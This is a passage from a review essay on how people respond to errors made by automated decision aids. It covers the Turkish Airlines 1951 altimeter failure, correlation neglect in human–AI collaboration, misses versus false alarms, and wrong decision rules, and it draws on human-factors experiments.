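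*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a data error in real use. Workers at a child welfare hotline used a risk score to help screen calls about possible maltreatment, and a technical glitch caused some of the inputs about families' past contact with the service to be miscalculated. The workers could still look up the correct information in the data system and override the score. The study concludes that being able to override the score reduced the harm from the errors. The errors were not randomly assigned, but the workers were trained staff making decisions that mattered.

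Recent experiments on AI advice seldom seem to use wrong input data. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates studies by how the researchers introduced the error. The entries include incorrect advice on solving mazes, wrong answers from a language model to law-school admission questions, and an AI-generated customer persona that made up a reply to an unanswerable question. In each of these, the user sees a wrong output but has no faulty reading or record to find.

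### A failed altimeter: Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul stalled on its approach to Amsterdam and crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The crash began with a single wrong number, although Van Paassen and colleagues use it as an example of functions interfering with each other. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

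The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing the echo of a radio signal from the ground. During the approach the left one read −8 feet, while the right one was correct. The Board could not find the cause of the false reading. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left system had flagged an error. The left system flagged none because it classed −8 feet as a valid reading.

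The autothrottle is supposed to cut the engines to idle for touchdown when the aircraft is below 27 feet with its flaps out. When the crew began their descent from 2,000 feet, the remaining conditions for this mode were met, and the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right-hand altimeter. It kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell. Both devices acted directly rather than giving advice, and the pilots' job was to supervise them.

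The captain's display showed −8 feet, but the first officer's showed the true height. The safety pilot, who was there because the first officer was still in training, pointed out the altimeter error to the captain. But the crew did not know which systems used the bad reading. Their manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying, and the Board concluded that the crew could not have known this.

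The psychologist and pilot Sidney Dekker studied the crew's actions for the Board. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), he argues that the crew would have believed they had already protected the flight from the fault, because the right autopilot had its own altimeter.

The approach also made the wrong mode hard to notice. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up above the normal descent path, so it had to lose height and speed together, which calls for idle power. For about 75 of the last 100 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft did what the crew wanted. The one sign of the wrong mode was the word "RETARD" on the displays, which also appears in a normal descent. After that, the evidence was that the engines stayed at idle when they should have sped up. Dekker cites research showing that people find it very hard to notice when something fails to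 happen, particularly when everything up to then has matched their expectations.

Clearer signs came in the last 25 seconds. At 750 feet the speed dropped below the 144 knots that the crew had selected. The box around the airspeed then turned amber and flashed for nine seconds, while the pilots were doing the landing checklist. They reacted at 460 feet, when the control column shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, the captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. Full power came nine seconds after the warning, with about 350 feet left, but recovering from a stall in this aircraft takes 500 to 800 feet.

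#### What the investigation established about the crew

The Board found that the pilots had failed to monitor their speed and had carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. They should also have broken off the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished preparing to land. But the Board wrote that it was "not clear" why they missed the loss of speed in those last 25 seconds, and it offered the checklist and the design of the speed display as contributing factors.

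*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020), a study of image labelling, mentions in passing that people believe the pilots' over-reliance on the autopilot partly caused the crash. The crew did over-rely in the behavioural sense, since they left the speed to automation that was no longer controlling it. But that automation was the autothrottle, which had the bad data, while the autopilot had the right height and held the right path. Also, nobody measured the pilots' trust. The investigators had voice and flight recordings, and these fit Dekker's explanation at least as well. A pilot with quite modest trust in automation could misunderstand the wiring and think that one particular fault can't reach the engines.

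Some critics argue that the Board was too easy on Boeing. A New York Times investigation, also carried by the NZ Herald, found that the Board had excluded or played down criticism of the company after objections from an American team that included Boeing and federal safety officials. NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch Safety Board to downplay tech faults* (2020) reports that the Board also left out most of Dekker's study. Some of his thinking remains in the official report, which calls the event an "automation surprise" and blames the training material for giving pilots an incomplete picture of the system.

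The dispute affects the choice of remedy. In 2004 Boeing had reviewed two incidents in which negative altimeter readings triggered the same mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided that safety was not at risk, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. This view had some support, since every other crew with a similar altimeter problem had managed to deal with it, according to a summary by the Dutch Safety Board (2010). After the crash, Boeing's advice to crews was in effect, as Dekker describes it, to mistrust the machine and watch it harder. He objected that this left in place a design in which one failed sensor could cause the whole sequence.

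Intermittent faults also tend not to appear when somebody checks for them. The crews in two similar incidents shortly before the accident didn't report them because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground and did not recur on the return flight. None of the 550 safety reports that Turkish Airlines pilots filed in 2008 mentioned the radio altimeters.

### When the operator and the aid share the same evidence

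The pilots of Flight 1951 could compare the faulty altimeter with a working one. Many operators have no such check because their screens show the same number that the aid uses.

Suppose the harbour's speed sensor puts 10% of ships on the wrong side of the limit. An operator who judges speed by looking out of the window also misjudges 10% of them, and the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. The sensor and the operator are both right for 81% of ships and both wrong for 1%, so when they agree, the chance of a mistake is 1/82, or about 1.2%. Their agreement is strong evidence that the aid is right. Another operator reads the speed off the sensor and so always agrees with the aid. The chance of a mistake is still 10%, so this agreement is no evidence, though it may be just as reassuring.

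Shared evidence can also change a decision that was right. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already includes a key test result. Some invented numbers show the effect. A patient is as likely as not to have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 1. A blood test is positive, and positive results are three times as common in sick people as in healthy ones. The doctor's examination turns up a sign that is four times as common in healthy people. The odds of disease are now:

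1 × 3 × ¼ = 0.75, a probability of 43%

The AI, which has seen only the blood test, then reports that the patient probably has the disease. It has added nothing, but a doctor who treats the report as separate evidence multiplies by three again:

1 × 3 × ¼ × 3 = 2.25, a probability of 69%

The doctor now thinks disease is more likely than not because of a test result that the calculation already included. If the laboratory had mixed up the samples, the doctor would be counting its mistake twice.

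#### A model of correlation neglect

Economists call this habit correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) develops the earlier framework and works out when the habit does harm. In its model, a person and an AI each have a set of cues about a yes-or-no question. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The capability τ of each measures how informative their cues are in total. Someone who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a proportion.

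Two parameters describe how the person uses the AI:

- Correlation awareness (α̂) runs from 0, for someone who treats the two sets of cues as entirely separate, to 1, for someone who allows for the overlap correctly.
- Trust (β̂) is the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence compared with the ideal weight for the overlap they perceive. A value of 1 is no discount, and lower values mean that the person plays the AI's evidence down.

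This "trust" is a weight in a decision, so it is closer to reliance than to an attitude.

With α̂ = 0, the person adds β̂ times the AI's evidence to their own, and their accuracy is:

Φ( (τ_H + β̂τ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β̂²τ_A + 2β̂λτ_A)) )

Here H is the human and A is the AI. The final term under the root is the penalty for counting shared cues twice. Take a person with τ_H = 1 who is right 76.0% of the time alone, already has 90% of the AI's cues, ignores the overlap and applies no discount. The formula gives:

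| AI's capability τ_A | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% |

As the AI improves from 0.1 to 0.3, the person gets slightly worse, because a better AI has more cues to repeat and only a tenth of them are new. The person returns to their unaided accuracy when the AI reaches 0.8, and exceeds it as the AI improves further. Someone with full awareness and no discount would never do worse with the AI than without it.

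The effect is small in the model. At β̂ = 1, the person's predicted accuracy is at most about 1.4 percentage points below their unaided accuracy, even with complete overlap. Someone who gives the AI more weight than that can lose much more accuracy. Giving it less weight offers some protection because harm is possible only when the overlap, λ, is greater than 1 − β̂/2. A person who halves the weight is therefore not harmed unless the overlap exceeds 0.75. Kong and colleagues conclude that full weight is not always the best target. Low reliance on a fairly accurate aid can be sensible if the aid mostly repeats what the person already knows.

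The parameter estimates come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI's help, but the workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the ideal weight. Workers who used the stronger model, GPT-4o, were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. The data rule out that workers completely neglected the overlap, but don't show how aware of it they were.

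Correlation neglect posed little danger in this setting. At a weight of 0.285, even a person who completely ignored the overlap could be harmed only if it exceeded about 0.86, and the estimates were 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. But people answering exam questions bring knowledge of their own, whereas an operator who can see a ship only through the aid's own speed reading and camera image has an overlap close to 1, because a wrong reading misleads both the operator and the aid. Applying the model to a broken sensor is an inference, since the cues in the model are only noisy.

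## What do people do when the aid puts things in the wrong category?

In version (b) of the harbour aid, the speed readings are right, but the classifier labels ten fast tankers as cargo ships, so the aid raises no alarm for them. These errors are called misses. If the classifier instead labelled fast cargo ships as tankers, the operator would get false alarms. Many experiments on classification errors use two categories, such as "mine" and "no mine", and compare how people respond to misses and false alarms.

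### Trading misses for false alarms

Lowering an aid's threshold for warning reduces its misses but increases its false alarms. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) studied this tradeoff in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, using an aid that marks possible naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. They used two settings, with 100 images at each, and half of the images contained a mine.

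| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Empty images marked | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Correct outputs | 83 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chance that a marked image has a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that an unmarked image is empty | 80% | 88% |

The aid makes 17 mistakes at either cut-off setting, and its sensitivity hardly changes. Among the steps from data to advice, a cut-off like this is part of the rule, but the user sees only which images are marked.

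The last two rows show why the two errors should, in theory, affect different behaviours. At the alarm-prone setting, a mark is less likely to be right, so people have a reason to comply with it less often. An unmarked image is more likely to be empty, so they have a reason to rely more on the absence of a mark. An aid prone to misses should have the opposite effects. If false alarms are very common, people may start to ignore correct alarms too.

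### Do the two errors change different behaviours?

Earlier experiments only partly support this division. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) review them in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* and report that misses and false alarms each reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, although false alarms reduced compliance more. One plausible reason is that people form a single opinion of the aid, so someone annoyed by its false alarms may also stop trusting it when it raises no alarm.

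A false alarm is also easier to notice than a miss, and people may react to it more strongly for that reason alone. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two errors equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Trust fell by similar amounts in both cases. But people acted on warnings more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied more on the absence of a warning when it was prone to false alarms. The theory predicts this pattern, and differences in how noticeable the errors are can't explain it here.

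The mine-detection results are less clear. Seventy people (average age 20) used the aid at both settings and clicked where they thought there was a mine. Before each block of images, Knocton and colleagues told half of them how many false alarms to expect. As in the drone study, trust did not differ significantly between the settings, but the informed group trusted the aid more than the other group did.

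People in the uninformed group became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms. Their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01, while the informed group's fell only from 1.12 to 1.09. This shift doesn't show whether people complied more or less with each mark, so it can't be read as a reversal of the cry-wolf effect. The criterion covers all images, marked and unmarked, and the alarm-prone setting marked 57 images instead of 45. A person who accepted the same share of marks at both settings would therefore have reported more mines at the alarm-prone one.

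The briefing was also inaccurate. It told people to expect false alarms on 24% or 12% of trials, but those were the rates among images without mines. The rates over all trials were 12% and 6%. The informed group may have trusted the aid more because someone had warned them about its errors, not because they had an accurate picture of it. Their trust did not lead to better detection. By their second block without the aid, participants were right 84% of the time, compared with 81% and 82% with it.

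### Why misses are harder to catch

Matzen and colleagues ran five online experiments with a simple search task. Each image showed ten letters on a cloudy background, and people had to say whether any of them was a perfect T. The others were lopsided Ts that looked a little like Ls. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers placed the boxes themselves so they could choose which mistakes the "model" made. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

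Without any boxes, 37 people were right 80% of the time and found about 74% of the Ts. In the next experiment, with 208 people, the boxes were right on 50% to 95% of images, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose from 87% with the worst model to 97% with the best. Even a model that was wrong half the time seemed to help, although the workers in this experiment also had better records, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

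When the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than people who searched without a model. They found 66% of the missed Ts when the model was right on 70% of images, and 52% when it was right on 90%. They corrected false alarms much more often, rejecting 94% of them when the model was 70% accurate and 89% when it was 90% accurate.

A person can catch a false alarm just by looking at the letter in the box, but to catch a miss they have to search all ten letters, with nothing on the screen to prompt the search. Response times in a third experiment, with 587 people, fit this explanation. People answered faster when they accepted a false alarm than when they caught one, probably because they had skipped the check. When the aid missed the T, right and wrong answers took about equally long, which suggests that people often searched and still failed to find it.

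The third experiment also varied the mix of errors while keeping their number constant. The table shows the results for a model that made 12 errors in 120 images.

| Errors made by the model | False alarms caught | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 false alarms | 64% | – |
| 8 false alarms, 4 misses | 89% | 44% |
| 6 false alarms, 6 misses | 62% | 36% |
| 4 false alarms, 8 misses | 50% | 26% |
| 12 misses | – | 37% |

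In the three mixed groups, people caught more errors of both kinds when false alarms were more common, though the trend for misses was not statistically significant. Matzen and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easy to spot, so they remind people that the model makes mistakes and keep them alert. If so, the group that saw only false alarms should have been the most alert, but it caught just 64% of them. The pattern also disappeared when the model was right on only 70% of images. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the 89% figure may be partly due to chance.

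People who overestimated the model's accuracy caught fewer of its errors. In the group whose model was right half the time, they answered correctly in 67% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Overconfidence in the model may have made them careless, or they may have overestimated it because they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

The last two experiments changed the instructions. In one, with 303 people, some participants read that correctly identifying the images without a T mattered most. Depending on the model's accuracy, they caught 36% to 51% of its misses, compared with 20% to 30% for people who read that all images mattered equally. This makes sense because an image with a missed T looks at first like one without a T, so the instruction led people to search the unmarked images. In the other experiment, with 300 people, a direct warning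 that the model might miss Ts worked less well, and those who received it caught 30% to 32% of the misses.

False alarms can still be more harmful than misses when people are busy. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which people performed a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor another system. They did worse when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. With the miss-prone aid, they watched the raw data themselves. The alarm-prone aid slowed them down because they had to evaluate every alert, and they also made more mistakes when the alerts were correct. In the letter task, checking a false alarm took only a glance, and people had nothing else to do. The harm from each error therefore depends a good deal on how long it takes to check a warning and what else the operator has to attend to.

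### Errors in both directions, or in one kind of case

An aid that only misses things is at least predictable, because its warnings are always right. Su (2026, *When Errors Cut Both Ways*) compared an aid that only missed deceptive restaurant reviews with one that also wrongly flagged genuine ones. The 51 participants each judged 36 reviews with an aid that was wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. Trust fell further when the aid made both kinds of error, and further still at higher error rates, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Each of the six groups had only about eight or nine people, so this is at best preliminary evidence. No group had an aid that made only false alarms, so even a larger version of the study couldn't show whether people minded the combination of errors or just the false alarms.

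An aid's mistakes can also cluster in one kind of case, as when the harbour classifier fails only on tankers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples made up of dark and light cells, and the simulated aid gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark. People working alone misclassified only 4% of these samples. Two groups with the aid misclassified 32% and 35%, so the wrong advice led people to misclassify samples that most could have classified correctly on their own. On samples that were 40% dark, where the advice was right, the aided groups misclassified 5% and 3%, compared with 13% for people working alone.

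### More than two categories

With two categories, a wrong label is always the opposite of the right one. An aid that identifies pills has many possible labels, and the effect of a wrong one depends on what the pharmacist has already done. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, illustrate this with a pharmacist called Sarah, who has to fill a bottle with medication X. A camera scans the filled bottle, the aid identifies the pills, and a red flag appears if they are not X. Five things can happen:

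| Case | Sarah fills the bottle with | The aid identifies | Signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | Green | Correct approval |
| B | X | Y | Red | False alarm |
| C | Z | Z | Red | Correct warning |
| D | Z | Y | Red | Correct warning, wrong label |
| E | Z | X | Green | False reassurance |

In case A, Sarah and the aid are both right. In case B, Sarah has filled the bottle correctly, but the aid gives her reason to doubt it, and she may waste time or even replace the right pills. In case C, she learns that the bottle holds the wrong drug and which drug it is. In case D, the aid mistakes one wrong drug for another, but the red flag still appears, so the classification error doesn't change the advice. In case E, Sarah has filled the bottle with the wrong drug and the aid has classified it as the right one. If she accepts the green light, the patient gets the wrong drug.

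Kim and colleagues tested these cases on 35 students, with three-dimensional shapes in place of pills. In each of 60 rounds, the student saw a reference object and had 15 seconds to find a rotated view of it among five pictures. The aid then showed the object it identified in the chosen picture, and the student had ten seconds to click "I was right" or "I was wrong". Afterwards the screen showed the correct answer, and the student rated their trust in the aid.

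The aid identified the chosen picture correctly in 70% of rounds and wrongly in 20%. In the remaining 10%, it displayed the reference object whatever the student had chosen, so the identification was correct if the student had chosen the right picture and falsely reassuring otherwise.

Cases D and E are the most useful to compare, because the student's first choice and the aid's label are wrong in both. Students correctly rejected their first choice 62.7% of the time after the wrong label in case D, but only 24.2% of the time after the false reassurance in case E. They also decided faster in case E, in 3.3 seconds instead of 4.8. Trust fell by an average of 7.0 points in case E and 0.8 in case D. False reassurance was rare, and four of the students never experienced it, so the exact figures are uncertain.

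The students were not foolish to accept reassurance. Suppose a student's first choices are right 70% of the time. The aid displays the reference object after 80% of right choices and 10% of wrong ones, so the chance that a reassured student is right is:

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.56 / 0.59 ≈ 95%

Accepting every match would be a good policy overall, but it would fail every time in case E. A student who sees a different object has weaker evidence. On the same assumption, their first choice is wrong about 66% of the time, so they have more reason to stop and look again.

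*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports that, across all five cases, false reassurance reduced trust the most, followed by false alarms (case B). In most cases, wrong labels reduced trust by more than right labels increased it. Trust also fell further after a wrong label when the student's final answer was wrong, which Kim and colleagues call outcome bias. But if trust is the attitude that an aid will help, it is fairly reasonable to forgive a wrong label that led to the right decision.

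The students knew about every mistake because the screen showed them the correct answer. A pharmacist who hands over the wrong pills after the aid approves them may never learn of the mistake. The mistake would then not reduce the pharmacist's trust, and the pharmacist might even count the check as a success for the aid.

Kim, Lester and Yang (2025) studied the effects of error type again in *Beyond Binary Decisions*. The vendor OwnYourAI, in a second-hand account titled *Enterprise AI Analysis*, reports the same basic result, that false reassurance led to the worst performance, the largest loss of trust and the fastest wrong decisions. It also reports that a wrong label that still prompted a second look led to about as many right decisions as a correct label did, and slightly raised trust. The account gives no figures for these effects, so it adds little support for the 2023 results.

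Correct warnings help professionals. In a mock verification task in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs when working alone. They rejected 91.8% when a plain AI aid correctly advised them to, and 96.1% when the aid also displayed its uncertainty. Because pharmacists working alone missed nearly one wrong drug in five, an aid that wrongly approves a drug could do considerable harm.

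### Cases the aid was never trained on

Some objects fit none of a classifier's categories. If the harbour's software has categories only for tankers and cargo ships, it will misclassify a ferry as one or the other.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, compared ordinary classification errors with errors on things the model could not recognise. They asked 130 people to supervise a model that labelled pictures of animals as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, people had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, five of which were wrongly labelled, and correct the mistakes. For one group, the model confused cats with dogs. For the other, it labelled squirrels and other small mammals as cats or dogs, and participants knew it could not recognise these animals. In both groups, every mistake had a yellow border,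 which meant low confidence.

People who saw the model fail on unfamiliar animals gave higher ratings to statements such as "It is clear how the machine learning algorithm completes its tasks" (an average of 3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85 in the other group). Their written answers suggest this was because they could explain the mistakes by the model's training, while the other group had to guess at causes such as poor lighting or an unusual breed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they were to rely on it. The difference in understanding was modest (p = 0.039) and would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing four ratings.

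The group with unfamiliar animals corrected fewer of the five mistakes, 4.25 on average compared with 4.57, but made each correction about half a second faster. Harris and colleagues had expected them to be both faster and more accurate. The researchers suggest that these people may have become complacent because the yellow borders marked the strange animals so reliably, but warn that such a small difference could be spurious. Since the yellow borders marked every mistake, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model labels a squirrel as a cat with high confidence. Ordinary classifiers tend to report high confidence even for things outside their training.

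### How accurate different mistakes feel

People can't count a mistake against an aid if they don't recognise it as one. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) used sentences that shoppers had written to describe either a laptop or a jacket. Some were easy to classify, such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were practically impossible, such as one saying only that the shopper wanted something cheap and new. The researchers knew the right answers because they knew which product each shopper had been describing.

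Three groups of 45 people saw the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind, with labels from an invented classifier. It mislabelled eight of them, so its accuracy was 73% for every group. The groups differed only in where the mistakes fell. After saying whether they agreed with each label, people estimated how many had been correct:

| Where the eight mistakes fell | Estimated accuracy | Overall rating (out of 7) |
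|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible sentences | 78% | 5.87 |

All three estimates of accuracy differed significantly from one another. People noticed nearly every mistake on the easy sentences. On the impossible ones, they agreed with 67% of the labels, although only 20% were right. Even if they accepted both correct labels, they must also have accepted more than half of the eight wrong ones. Several said they accepted the label when in doubt.

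Ambiguous cases can also make a perfect classifier seem less accurate. Two further groups saw a classifier that made no mistakes, and people rated it as less accurate when some of the sentences were difficult or impossible to classify than when all were easy. A designer could therefore make an aid seem more accurate by choosing easier cases, without improving the classifier.

Papenmeier and colleagues asked participants to estimate accuracy, but did not measure trust or give them a decision with anything at stake. They also did not say who or what had produced the labels, so participants may not have been thinking of an automated aid. Still, the highest and lowest estimates differed by 12 percentage points, and that difference came entirely from moving the same number of errors to different sentences.

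### When people can see the faulty step

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately mislabeled items and gave participants no way to tell what had caused the errors. A missing box around a T could result from a blurred image, a poor classifier or a cut-off set too high. Participants would have seen the same screen in each case, so their responses can't show whether a classification error affects people differently from a data error or a rule error. The errors on squirrels come closest to an exception, because participants had been given a reason why the model would get squirrels wrong.

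Concept bottleneck models show their intermediate step by naming the features they have detected. An exploratory analysis in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that wrong features can lead people to reject a final label even when it is correct. An experiment that shows only the final label could not detect this effect. When people could correct the features themselves, such errors had almost no effect on the accuracy of their decisions.

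## What do people do when the aid's decision rule is wrong?

When an aid's decision rule is wrong, everything it shows about the case can still be true. In the harbour, the aid recorded every ship's speed and type correctly, but tankers passed without a warning because somebody had set the speed limit too high. A wrong limit is the simplest of several kinds of rule error.

### Forms of rule error

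Take an invented hospital aid that helps a nurse spot patients who are getting worse. It gives 2 points for fast breathing (B), 1 for a fast pulse (P) and 1 for a fever (F), and it sounds an alert at 3 points:

score = 2B + P + F, with an alert if the score is 3 or more

Each letter is 1 if the patient has the sign and 0 if not. Suppose this rule is right, so the patients who need attention are those with fast breathing and at least one other sign. The table shows what happens when one thing goes wrong.

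| Fault | What has changed | Who gets wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | The alert needs 4 points | Patients with fast breathing and only one other sign get no alert |
| Wrong weight | A fever counts for 2 points | Patients with a fever and a fast pulse, but normal breathing, cause false alarms |
| Missing factor | Fever does not count at all | Patients with fast breathing and a fever, but a normal pulse, get no alert |
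| Outdated rule | The ward now admits people on beta blockers, drugs that slow the pulse | Some patients with fast breathing get no alert because the drug hides a second sign |

Different rule errors can produce identical advice. If the aid gave fast breathing 1 point instead of 2, it would alert the nurse only to patients with all three signs, exactly as it would with a threshold of 4. The nurse could treat the two faults alike, because the same patients need checking, but an engineer would need to know which fault to fix. If the weight was the real fault, lowering the threshold to 2 would bring back the missing alerts but also cause false alarms for patients with a fever, a fast pulse and normal breathing.

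The outdated rule omits a factor that used not to matter. The formula never took account of beta blockers, and this did no harm while nobody on the ward was taking them. A rule can therefore become wrong without anyone changing it, and the tests it passed when the hospital installed it are weak evidence that it works for the hospital's current patients.

### Why the errors repeat, and when an operator can learn the pattern

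A fixed rule gives the same advice whenever it gets the same inputs. Let D be the set of cases in which the aid's rule and the right rule disagree. If the aid has no other fault, it is wrong in every case in D and right in every other case, so:

reliability = 1 − (share of cases that fall in D)

The share of patients the aid gets wrong depends on the patients as well as the rule. Suppose the rule leaves out fever, and 2% of patients in summer have fast breathing, a fever and a normal pulse. The aid is then 98% reliable. If the share of such patients rises to 10% in the flu season, reliability falls to 90%, although the aid has not changed.

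Errors from a biased sensor, or from a classifier that fails on one type of ship, can be as regular as errors from a wrong rule. But a nurse who has worked out the pattern of a rule error can use the chart to identify the doubtful cases, as the harbour operator could use the recorded speeds.

The nurse needs feedback on cases in D to work out the pattern, because the two rules agree on all other cases. If q is the share of cases in D, and the nurse later learns the truth about a share r of them, an informative case occurs on average once every 1/(qr) patients. With q at 2% and r at one quarter, that is one patient in 200. The nurse also has to see the inputs, because "no alert" and a bad outcome aren't enough to tell that the pattern involves fever.

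False alarms probably give the pattern away sooner than misses, because they bring the nurse to the bedside, where the patient is breathing normally.

Operators who think they already know the right rule don't have to wait for feedback to judge the aid's rule, but they may be mistaken. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes pilots who respond late to a cockpit alerting system's commands or don't follow them exactly. If the command is right, this is under-reliance. A pilot who judges the danger by different criteria from the system's can't tell from the command alone which criteria are wrong.

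### What a wrong recommendation costs

Several experiments have compared aids that only give information with aids that recommend an action. They are relevant here because only aids that recommend actions need a rule for choosing them. In an early experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) used a target identification task. The aid's errors did more harm when it recommended an action than when it gave only the target's status and people had to decide for themselves.

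Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots on 20 simulated landing approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots flew without an aid. Nine had a status display, which showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane. The other nine had a command display, which also recommended how to respond.

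Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. According to Manzey and colleagues, this was mainly because pilots followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

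Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which units should engage which targets in a simulated command task. One aid only organised the information, while three others gave increasingly specific recommendations. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong advice reduced decision accuracy more with the recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60%, wrong advice reduced accuracy with both types. Manzey and colleagues add that accuracy fell most when the aid named a single best option.

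These three studies had similar results, but the results of Manzey and colleagues' own space capsule experiment were different. Fourteen engineering students used each of the three aids, and another 14 worked without one. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. It diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

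| Aid | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and actions carried out by the aid | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 students without an aid got that fault wrong. The wrong diagnosis clearly did harm, but the harm did not depend significantly on how much the aid did beyond diagnosing. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 30 percentage points.

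The most automated aid did make students less thorough in one respect, as they often skipped the intervention that would have confirmed or ruled out the most complex diagnoses. By contrast, an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used much the same task, found that people spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses when it would act unless they vetoed it. The comparison is hard to interpret because that aid always gave people a fixed period in which to object, so they were under less pressure to hurry.

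### Do these experiments show the effect of a wrong rule?

None of these comparisons isolates a wrong rule. The aid in the space capsule gave a wrong diagnosis, which is a classification error. The icing aid could have made one too. If it mistook ice on the tailplane for ice on the wing, its command would have been wrong even if its rule for each condition was correct. An experiment that varies only whether the aid makes recommendations can't separate the effect of a wrong rule from the effects of wrong data or wrong classifications.

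A pilot who believes a wrong status display and follows the correct procedure for the condition it shows will take the same action that the wrong command display would have recommended. So if both displays make the same classification error, the extra harm from the command display can't come from the error alone. One plausible explanation is that pilots who have to choose an action themselves reconsider the situation and sometimes notice that something doesn't fit, while a recommendation lets them skip that step.

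If that explanation is right, it should apply to rule errors too. Operators use their own rule when they choose the action, so that is also when they would notice that the aid's rule differs. This supports the view that wrong rules are particularly dangerous in aids that recommend actions, but it is an inference from experiments on other faults.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build in the space capsule. The aid would correctly diagnose a leaking valve but list the actions for a blocked one. Students might catch this more often than a wrong diagnosis, because they had learned the procedures and would not need to open any readings. Or they might catch it less often, because every reading they opened would confirm the diagnosis, and they could easily take this to confirm the whole recommendation.

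Some of Manzey and colleagues' other results support the pessimistic prediction. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after opening everything they needed to check it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower.

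Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". If the aid's rule were wrong, an operator could similarly look at a correct speed of 14 knots, see no warning and not realize that there should be one.

### Showing people the algorithm

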